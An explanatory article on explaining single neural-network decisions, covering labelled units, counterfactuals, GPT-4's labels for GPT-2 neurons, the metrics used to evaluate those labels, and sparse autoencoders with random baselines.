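# Explaining individual neural-network decisions through labelled units and training examples

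## What it means to explain one decision of a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an X-ray image or a sentence, into an output, such as a diagnosis or the next word. Its rules are not written by programmers. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The finished network consists of those numbers, none of which a person could read as a reason for a decision. Explainable AI, a field that overlaps heavily with interpretability research, tries to supply the reasons afterwards. Some of this research describes how a network behaves in general, while some tries to explain a single decision, such as why the network rejected a particular diagnosis or flagged a particular invoice.

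Researchers have answered such questions in two main ways. One is to name components inside the network and report which of them were active, so that an explanation might read "bone spur present, joint space narrow". The other is to show the training examples that influenced the decision. Both kinds of explanation are easy to read but harder to verify, and what there is to verify depends on how a network computes.

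### Units, activations and scores

The network receives its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. A layer is a set of units, which older sources call "nodes" or "neurons". In the simplest design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Each layer's activations are the input to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers because a user never sees their activations. The last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. In a language model the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

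Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with many examples. Because the comparison uses only the output, nothing in the procedure ties a hidden unit to fever, fur or grammar unless the designers deliberately add a further target. People add labels later, usually by looking at the inputs on which a unit's activation is high and guessing what they have in common. Each label refers to a concept, a property that a person can recognise.

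### What DARPA asked for

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, briefed researchers who might bid for a new programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2016), lists six questions that users have about an AI system. Two concern a single decision: "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The other four concern when the system succeeds, when it fails, when a user can trust it and how to correct its errors. The answers were meant for an end user who depends on the system, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its alerts to pursue. The programme's list of aims began with explaining individual decisions and ended with helping users to correct the system's mistakes, which was marked "perhaps".

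The DARPA programme began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes three strategies. One, "model induction", treats the network as a black box and fits a simpler, readable model to its behaviour. Another replaces the network with a kind of model that has a more readable structure. The third, "deep explanation", works on the network itself, and the paper lists ways of tying concepts to hidden nodes among the promising techniques. In an AFCEA interview, *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, Gunning listed labelling the nodes as the first strategy. He explained that researchers were finding that some nodes in image networks correspond to reusable parts such as a dog's tail, a wall or a door. For prominent units without a label, the plan was to gather clusters of examples that activate the unit and look for a label in what the examples share.

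A drawing in Gunning and Aha's article shows the hoped-for result. A current network outputs "This is a cat" with a probability of 0.93. The future network also says that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and adds "It has this feature", apparently for a feature with no ready name. DARPA also required experiments with human users, since an explanation that satisfies its designers may still be useless to an analyst.

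### Units with several meanings

The plan works best if each unit has one meaning, but units often seem to have several. Researchers call such units polysemantic. A well-known example from an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One unit in a small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If a label names only one of a unit's meanings, it will wrongly explain any decision in which the unit is responding to another.

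The leading explanation for polysemantic units was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than units and so stores them in overlapping combinations. But polysemantic units can arise without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a network could use two units to represent two concepts, raising both units for the first concept, and raising unit A while lowering unit B for the second. The concepts don't interfere with each other, but unit A rises for both, so they look mixed when each unit is read separately.

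Many researchers therefore stopped relying on single units. They trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a network's activations using a few active features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of units, and researchers label it as they would a single unit.

In 2026 opinion began to swing back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary units of a language model are as sparse a basis for describing its computation as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata (2026) went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. In his account, a unit starts with one meaning and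 gains related ones. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary only to someone who missed the middle step. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

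Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of units in a related model, then gave the descriptions to another model as a judge. The judge could tell passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a lenient comparison, since even a vague label such as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. They also report that some units remain genuinely polysemantic.

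Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the output on a given input. A unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in only about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This may be the most useful result for explaining one decision, because a unit that contributes several concepts across all inputs may still contribute only one of them in the case at hand. They also show that a label can miss what a unit contributes. One unit in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output towards "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the unit activates does not mention John.

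Even with good labels, there may be too many units to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its average prediction error to 2.9%. Across 23 open models, the share of units needed mostly fell as models grew, but the number needed rose in every family of ordinary design. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These counts are for preserving the whole prediction, over every possible next token. Explaining why the model chose one particular answer over another may require far fewer units, so the wording of the question matters in practice.

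### Why this, and why not that

"Why did the network predict flu?" can mean several things. A contrastive question makes the meaning clear by naming an alternative, as in "Why did the network predict flu rather than meningitis?" The answer can then leave out anything that supports both diagnoses equally. DARPA's "Why not something else?" is a contrastive question that leaves the alternative unspecified.

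A counterfactual is a statement of what the output would have been if something had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such statements to everyone subject to an automated decision. In their example, a bank customer is told that the bank refused a loan because the customer's annual income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. In general form, the system returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score p′ if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, and so describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the decision is different.

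The closest counterfactual need not be the most helpful. An applicant can sometimes change jobs but cannot become younger, so Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals that differ in what they change. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. One can find the counterfactual by changing the input and running the system again, without labelling any hidden units. However, the counterfactual describes only the system. One of their footnotes gives the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" would be a true account of her belief, even though the belief has no basis in fact.

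Doctors often reason from missing signs. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, flu is more likely than pneumonia. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrowed the medical term "pertinent negative" for a sign whose absence is necessary for the decision to stand. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of signs whose presence is enough to yield the same decision. Both support the decision, unlike the evidence against it that many other methods highlight, such as a sign the patient has that makes flu less likely.

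Their method finds pertinent negatives by search. Call the input x₀, the network's answer t₀, and an addition to the input δ. The method may only add to the input, never take away, and it looks for the δ that minimises

c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The term f is the score of t₀ on the altered input minus the highest score of any other answer. It falls as another answer's score rises relative to that of t₀, and stops falling once that answer leads by a chosen margin κ. The next two terms penalise large or scattered additions. The last term uses an autoencoder, AE, which is a separate network trained to reproduce realistic inputs. This term is large when the altered input looks unrealistic. Without a term like this, a search can find meaningless specks that change the answer. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

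The method was tested on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. It explained why the network read one image as a "3" partly by the absence of a short horizontal line at the top, since a line there would have made the digit a "5". Two established methods that mark relevant pixels did not pick out the missing line. The evidence for the digits is a set of examples that readers can judge by eye.

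### A diagnosis worked through

Suppose that a network reads patient records, and that its last hidden layer has three units labelled "fever", "cough" and "stiff neck". Each has an activation of 1 when the sign is present and 0 when it is absent. The network computes two scores:

Flu = 2 × fever + 1.5 × cough − 1 × stiff neck

Meningitis = 1.5 × fever − 0.5 × cough + 3 × stiff neck

A patient has a fever and a cough but no stiff neck. Flu scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and meningitis scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The standard formula for turning these scores into probabilities gives flu about 92%.

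An attribution divides the credit for an output among the things that went into it. For the flu score alone, fever earns 2.0 and cough 1.5, so fever looks like the main reason. The contrastive question concerns the gap between the scores, which is 2.5, and here the order changes:

| Sign | Weight for flu minus weight for meningitis | Activation | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
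| Cough | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Stiff neck | −1 − 3 = −4.0 | 0 | 0 |

Fever raises both scores by nearly the same amount, so it contributes little to the gap between them. Cough accounts for four fifths of that gap, and stiff neck accounts for none.

The stiff-neck unit gets no credit for the flu diagnosis, but activating it could have changed that diagnosis. If the unit had activation s, flu's lead over meningitis would be 2.5 − 4s, which reaches zero at s = 0.625. Above that, the diagnosis becomes meningitis, and with a fully stiff neck meningitis scores 4.0 and flu 2.5. Removing the cough, which gets most of the credit, still leaves flu ahead by 2.0 to 1.5. Removing the fever leaves it ahead by 1.5 to −0.5.

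Both calculations are correct. The attribution divides up the existing gap, and the counterfactual finds a change that would close it. A doctor deciding what to examine before sending the patient home needs the counterfactual, because the attribution chart gives stiff neck a bar of length zero. In the terms of Dhurandhar and colleagues, the missing stiff neck is a pertinent negative, and the cough is a pertinent positive, since a patient with only a cough would still get the answer flu.

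Stiff neck scores zero only because the attribution measures everything from zero. If the reference is instead a patient whose stiff-neck unit is 0.25, perhaps the average for the ward, the absence of a stiff neck contributes −4 × (0 − 0.25) = 1.0 in favour of flu. An attribution can therefore give credit to something absent, but the amount depends on the chosen reference point, and the doctor still can't tell from it where the diagnosis flips.

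The shares add up exactly here because the scores are plain weighted sums. In a deep network, changing one unit alters many later ones, often unevenly, so an attribution is usually an approximation. The direct check is an intervention, which sets the unit to a chosen value and reruns the rest of the network to see the output.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose the unit labelled "stiff neck" actually tracks whether the patient was admitted through the emergency ward. This mistake is easy to make if most patients with stiff necks in the training records came in as emergencies. Many of the records with the highest activations will then mention a stiff neck, and a person looking for what those records have in common will choose that as the label.

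The scores are still 3.5 and 1.0, the shares are still 0.5, 2.0 and 0, and the threshold is still 0.625. But it is false that the network would have diagnosed meningitis if the patient had had a stiff neck. A feverish, coughing patient with a stiff neck who walks in from a family doctor's surgery leaves the unit at 0 and is diagnosed with flu, while one with a supple neck who arrives by ambulance is diagnosed with meningitis. Setting the unit to 1 does not reveal the error, because it changes the diagnosis to meningitis, just as one would expect if the unit detected a stiff neck.

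Editing the record exposes the error. If we add "stiff neck", leave the route of admission unchanged and run the whole network again, the unit's activation doesn't change. Such tests need cases in which the labelled concept and the features that usually accompany it occur separately, and ordinary data may contain few of them. Gunning told AFCEA's interviewer about a real network that distinguished wolves from huskies by relying on snow, which appeared in all the wolf photographs and none of the husky ones. The researchers could see which part of the image the network was using, but reliance on the route of admission is much harder to notice among the entries of a hospital record.

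The false sentence about the stiff neck still makes medical sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that learns to imitate explanations written by people. Its explanations of a model's decisions will sound right whatever the model did. They warn that such an explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. People would be more likely to check an explanation that sounded absurd.

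Attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. They found "active" regions because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Running an explanation method on both a trained network and a random one is an easy way to check for a similar problem. If the method explains both equally readily, its results on the trained network don't show that the explanations depend on anything the network learned.

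Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. In *Position*, which calls for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) consider it necessary in most cases but insufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be informative. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. Of the 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness in some form. Of 34 researchers and practitioners asked about their own practice, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

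For explanations built on labelled units or training examples, the checking comes down to four questions:

1. Is the label accurate? It should predict the unit's activation on new inputs, including those where the concept appears without its usual companions. The emergency-ward unit fails here and nowhere else.
2. Does the unit cause the output? A unit can have an excellent label and no effect on the decision. Interventions settle this, whatever the unit's name.
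3. Did the cited training examples matter? An example may resemble the present case and have had no effect on the answer. Its influence is the change in the output that would follow from removing it and training again, which researchers usually have to estimate. Only 2% of the papers in the survey dealt with tracing outputs to training data.
4. Does the explanation help a person? Someone has to try it on the people who would use it, and see whether they decide better or catch more of the network's mistakes. In the same survey, 11% of papers included a study with users.

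## Machine-written labels for the neurons of GPT-2

Labelling units by hand is slow, because someone has to study the strongest activations of each unit. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, an early method for automating this work in image networks. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined where various concepts appear. For each unit, the method finds the image regions where activation is high and compares them with the outlines for each concept. It divides the area they share by their combined area, counting the overlap once, which gives the intersection over union. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the unit's label. The method can only choose among concepts that someone has outlined. This would be a severe limit for a language model, whose units may respond to anything people write about.

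In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019 with 48 layers of 6,400 units each.

### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels

The OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of GPT-2's training text, each 64 tokens long, through the model and recorded every unit's activation on every token. For each unit, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. GPT-4 replied with a short label such as "days of the week". *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives these details and reports a later rerun of the procedure with variations.

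In the second step, GPT-4 acted as a "simulator". It received the label and some excerpts that had not been used to write it, and predicted the unit's activation on each token without seeing the real values. If the label is good, someone who knows only the label should be able to tell where the unit will be active.

The last step compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is their correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated. For real activations a₁, a₂, … and simulated ones s₁, s₂, …, with averages ā and s̄, it is

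r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

For a unit labelled "days of the week", the simulator predicts activations of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1 on the five words "Closed on Wednesday and Thursday". If the real activations are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.79, even though the unit responds four times as strongly to Wednesday as to Thursday. A middling score can hide a large error. If the unit ignores Thursday altogether, the label is wrong about one of the two days, but the correlation is still 0.61.

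### Most labels scored poorly

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, gives an average score of only 0.15. Scores were lower in the later layers. OpenAI's announcement reported over 1,000 units with a score of at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the unit's strongest activations. A later count found about 1,700 such units, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI conceded that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the units with good labels were "not very interesting". The team also found interesting units that GPT-4 had failed to explain.

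Some of the units they describe are oddly specific. One responds to the word "had", but only where the text is about something that might have happened differently. Another responds to "together" only after "get". The automatic labels tended to miss such conditions, and Pichat and colleagues list excessive breadth as one of the labels' main faults.

A low score can mean that the unit has no short description, or that GPT-4 failed to find it. People wrote better labels than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low. Larger models wrote better labels than smaller ones, and the OpenAI team also raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise a label after seeing how the unit responded to them. Lee and colleagues tried changing the layout of the excerpts, such as by showing the plain text and then a list of the words that activated the unit. With the weaker GPT-3.5 writing the labels,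 this raised the average score on randomly chosen units from 0.10 to 0.12. With GPT-4, every layout scored about 0.12, so the original layout probably did not limit GPT-4's scores.

Five of the study's authors also rated GPT-4's labels by eye, using displays of each unit's activations. They gave an average of 4.4 out of 5 to labels for units that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. In the simulation test, labels for units chosen by the same rule had a correlation score of about 0.23. The scales differ, but a reader who saw only the ratings would think these labels far more reliable than the simulations suggest.

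OpenAI also acknowledged that the labels describe when a unit is active but not what the unit does next. A unit that responds to full stops might be preparing the model to write a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. OpenAI added that the labels describe a correlation in one body of text, so even a high-scoring label could do badly on text of a different kind.

### Testing the best labels

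In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both limits. They drew 300 labels at random from the method's highest-scoring labels, those with a score of at least 0.8. To see whether a label predicts activation, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the unit activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit, and checked whether those passages fit the label.

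The units responded to 64% of the phrases that fit their labels. Of the phrases that activated a unit, only 50% fit the label. The unit labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A unit labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not magenta. Randomly paired labels and units scored zero on the combined measure, so GPT-4's labels carried some information. But labels with errors this frequent are too unreliable to explain a medical or legal decision. Selecting labels with higher original scores would not help much, because among these 300 the original score had almost no relation to how well a label did in the new test.

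Part of the problem is that English is imprecise. More than 30% of all the labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, doesn't make clear whether lasagne counts, and "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves open whether the unit should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better, though the explanations would then lose much of their appeal to ordinary users.

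In the second test, the researchers checked whether the labelled units causally affect the model's output. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers would then run it again on the same sentence, but with the chosen unit set to the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the unit represents the year, the model should now output 2001.

They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. In each task they swapped the activations of a growing share of the units in a layer, starting with those whose labels best matched the concept. Except for numbers, picking units by their labels worked about as well as picking them at random. Units picked because their activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences had a far stronger effect, so the information was present in the layer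 but the labels were a poor guide to it.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single unit changed the answer in the expected way. Some labels could still be right, because other units may carry the same information and make up for the one that was changed. In the first layer, the 1,280 units (20%) that best followed a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. When explaining one decision, redundancy is almost as much of a problem as a bad label, because naming one unit as the reason for an answer is misleading if the answer would have been the same without it.

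### Why the strongest activations mislead

A label could score above 0.8 and then fail on half the cases because the original score used only ten excerpts for each unit, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 1,000 show animals, and 100 of those show dogs. If a unit activates on all 1,000 animals and GPT-4 labels it "dog", every dog activates the unit, but only 10% of the images that activate it show dogs. If a second unit activates only on the 100 dogs and GPT-4 labels it "animal", every image that activates it fits the label, but the unit does not activate on 90% of the animals.

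Treating each unit as simply on or off, the two mistakes look like this:

| Measure | "Dog" for the unit that responds to all animals | "Animal" for the unit that responds only to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images fitting the label that activate the unit | 100% | 10% |
| Activating images that fit the label | 10% | 100% |
| Images on which label and unit agree | 91% | 91% |
| Intersection over union | 0.10 | 0.10 |
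| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose a tester looks only at the 20 images with the highest activations. For the dog unit, all 20 show animals, so the label "animal" looks perfect. For the animal unit, all 20 may show dogs if dogs activate it most strongly, and then the label "dog" looks perfect too. The tester misses both errors because the images that would reveal them are not among the 20.

Adding five random images often fails to expose a label that is too broad. Only 9% of the images show an animal other than a dog, so there is a 62% chance that none of the five does, and then nothing in the sample contradicts the label "animal" for the dog unit. The problem is worse for rarer concepts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a unit responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance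 of including it, so the mistaken label will nearly always get a perfect score.

### Which measures notice a bad label

Researchers have scored labels in many other ways, often without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) used two simple checks to compare 18 measures. Both checks start with a good label and a list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test randomly removes about half the inputs from the list, as if the label had been too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, as if the label had been too broad. A measure passes if the change lowers its score by at least a small set amount for more than 90% of the units, both in real networks and in simulations with ideal units.

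Five of the 18 pass. They are:

- correlation, when the inputs are a fair sample of the whole set;
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first;
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks the trade-off between the two shares in the first two rows of the table above as the cut-off for "active" moves;
- the F1 score, which combines the same two shares at a single cut-off;
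- intersection over union, the measure that Network Dissection used.

Asking people whether the top images fit the label fails the extra-labels test on every unit. Plain agreement fails both tests, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor fit the label, and these easy cases far outnumber the rest. In the table above, agreement gives 91% to two seriously wrong labels. OpenAI's original scoring also fails, because of its choice of excerpts. Correlation on a fair sample detected the extra labels for nearly every real unit, but the same formula on a mixture of top and random inputs detected them for only 60%.

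Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose meaning is already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, although cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Correlation on top and random inputs scored only 0.66. Last-layer units have unusually clear meanings, so a measure that works on them could still work poorly on hidden units.

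### A fairer contest between labelling methods

With a sounder measure, it makes sense to compare ways of writing labels, but a thorough test needs people to say which inputs fit each label. Checking one label against all the images in a standard test set, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut this to 72 cents. They showed raters mainly the images most likely to affect the correlation, then reweighted the answers to correct for that selection. Because raters hired online were wrong about 13% of the time, they also allowed for mistakes and combined the raters' answers with estimates from SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image and a text match.

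They compared five methods on 100 randomly chosen units in each of two image networks, with 90 images and two raters for each label. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, which uses a separate image-and-text model to pick the label from a fixed list that best matches a unit's activations, came second with 0.16. Two methods in which large language models write free-form labels scored about 0.12, although one of them lets the model run its own experiments on edited or newly made images. That method cost about a dollar or less per unit. The fifth method also scored 0.12.

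The researchers suggest that Linear Explanations won because it fits labels to the whole range of a unit's activations, while the others concentrate on the highest. They add that language models write very accurate labels in some cases but are inconsistent, and that labels fitted only to the images that activate a unit most tend to be too specific. The result warrants some caution because members of the same research group developed both leading methods. The winning version also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, and the evaluation used SigLIP to help judge them. Linear Explanations still came first when the researchers removed SigLIP's estimate from the combined ratings, but its lead in both networks was only slightly larger than the statistical error.

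Even the winner scored only 0.19. Each method in this contest had to describe a unit with a single concept, and apparently one concept rarely describes a unit well. In an automatic test on the same networks, Linear Explanations scored higher when it could give a weighted list of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but such a label takes more effort to read and check.

### How many inputs a label needs

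A label chosen on one set of inputs may fit a unit less well than another label on a different set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how large this risk is by adapting results about how well a trained network will do on new data. Those results can be adapted because labelling is the reverse of training: it searches for a concept that matches a given unit, rather than a network that matches a given concept.

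Suppose a method chooses from a list of C candidate labels by measuring how often each agrees with the unit on n inputs. With probability 1 − δ, every measured agreement is within

r = √(ln(2C/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. The chosen label is then at most 2r worse than the best on the list, since at worst its own score came out too high by r and the best label's too low by r. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023, and the chosen label's agreement is within about five percentage points of the best available. The list can grow a good deal at little cost, because C appears inside a logarithm, but halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

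Agreement is one of the measures that fail the sanity checks. If a unit is active on one input in a thousand, a label that fits no input agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Measures that respond to rare concepts need more data. For the intersection over union, only inputs that activate the unit or fit the label count towards n. If there are 1,000 of those among the 10,000, the margin r rises to 0.073. Another popular measure is the chance that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. For a concept found in one input in a thousand, the margin is 0.73, which makes the guarantee worthless because the measure only runs from 0 to 1.

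Yan and colleagues also propose a way to show how uncertain a label is. They draw 100 new sets of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on each. They then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and show the user the whole group instead of a single label. If the group contains only one label, the choice hardly depends on which inputs were drawn. When they tried this on an image network, Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

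All of these guarantees depend on the list of candidate concepts. If the right concept is missing, the method will find the best of the wrong ones and may choose it every time. The test inputs must also resemble those the network will process in use. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray network with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that actually responds to one hospital's markings. More data will not expose the mistake if "hospital marking" isn't a candidate or if all the test images come from that hospital.

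### Testing a label on inputs made for the purpose

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of revealing examples by generating new ones for image networks. The method first discards units whose highest activations barely differ from their usual ones, because such units may have no clear function. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images with the highest activations, crops each to the region that activates the unit, and groups the crops so that a unit with several meanings can have several labels. It then proposes labels for each group and uses an image generator to make new pictures from each label. If the new pictures fail to activate the unit, the label is probably wrong.

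One unit's top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards strongly activated the unit 26% of the time, compared with 98% for pictures of the coats, so the beards presumably just happened to be in the top images. Across one network, pictures made from the method's labels activated their units 86% of the time, compared with 58% for pictures made from CLIP-Dissect's labels.

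That comparison is biased towards the new method, which uses the same test to discard bad labels and so is bound to do well on it. In the last layer, where the right answers are known, the two methods perform about equally well. The test also checks only whether inputs that fit the label activate the unit, which is the first row of the dog table. The label "dog" gets 100% there for a unit that responds to every animal. Oikarinen and colleagues had already warned that tests based on generated inputs favour labels that are too narrow. A label that passes has a real connection to the unit, but other things may also activate it.

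EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the equivalent test for text and notes a similar gap. A language model reads the label and writes passages that should activate the unit or feature. If the label is about the word "stop", the model might write many passages with "don't stop" and none with "won't stop", so the test would not show whether the second phrase activates the unit or feature.

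*NeuronScope* (2026) labels units in language models that have several meanings. It divides the passages that activate a unit into groups, one for each concept, and writes a label for each group. It then repeatedly revises each label, using the unit's activations to find where the wording is inaccurate. This could work well for explaining single decisions, because the passage in question would belong to one of the groups and a user could read only that group's label.

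### From neurons to features

The other response to units with several meanings is to label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. Another reason to do this, given in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, is that a language model's units are active on every input, whereas any one passage of text involves only a few concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to describe each input with only a few active features.

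Let x be the list of activations in one layer for one token. The autoencoder first computes a longer list, f, with one number for each feature, and then uses f to rebuild the original as closely as it can:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E, D, b and c are numbers set by training, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training makes the following total small, averaged over a large body of text:

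‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using features, and a larger λ makes fewer of them active. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the features tiny and the directions huge. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

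The earlier example of two concepts that share units A and B shows why this can help. If the first concept pushes the units in the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second pushes them in the direction (0.8, −0.6), a token with the first concept might give the activations (3, 4) and a token with the second (4, −3). An autoencoder that has found the two directions describes the first token as 5 of the first feature and none of the second, and the second token as 5 of the second feature and none of the first. Using the units as features would give the first token a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, compared with 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single-feature description.

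Oikarinen and colleagues think language models might write better labels for features than for ordinary units, because a feature with one meaning is easier to describe from the examples that activate it most. Researchers can also join the active features into a graph that traces how a model handled one prompt. But the features come from a second model, the autoencoder, and any of the first model's activity that it fails to reconstruct has no label, even though that activity may affect the decision.

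Labels for autoencoder features have the same scoring problem. EleutherAI points out that simulation scores reward a label for covering a feature's activations, and that random counterexamples do little to test whether the label is too broad. Larger autoencoders have rarer and more specific features, so a random passage is even less likely to show that a label is wrong.

### Random networks with readable features

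Experiments with random baselines have since cast doubt on what a good score means. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, then labelled and scored the features in the usual way. The scores were surprisingly close to those for a fully trained model. Other researchers kept the trained model but used a random autoencoder, and its features scored about as well as those of a trained autoencoder.

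A random network can have features with good labels, probably because the order comes from the text rather than the network. The network still turns the word "Thursday" into much the same activations each time, so a feature can respond to "Thursday" reliably and be labelled accurately. An autoencoder with random directions can also have features with good labels, since some of its many features will happen to line up with common words or topics.

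Defenders of sparse autoencoders can fairly reply that such labels are true. The feature does respond to "Thursday", and the score was only meant to measure how well a label predicts activation. Similar average scores also do not prove that the trained and random models have similar features, since the trained model might have features for irony or legal argument where the random one has features for single words. But many readers infer that a readable feature reveals something the model learned and uses. True labels do not support that inference, because a random network has readable features too, even though it makes no sensible decisions for them to explain.

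## A knee X-ray model that predicts named findings before the grade

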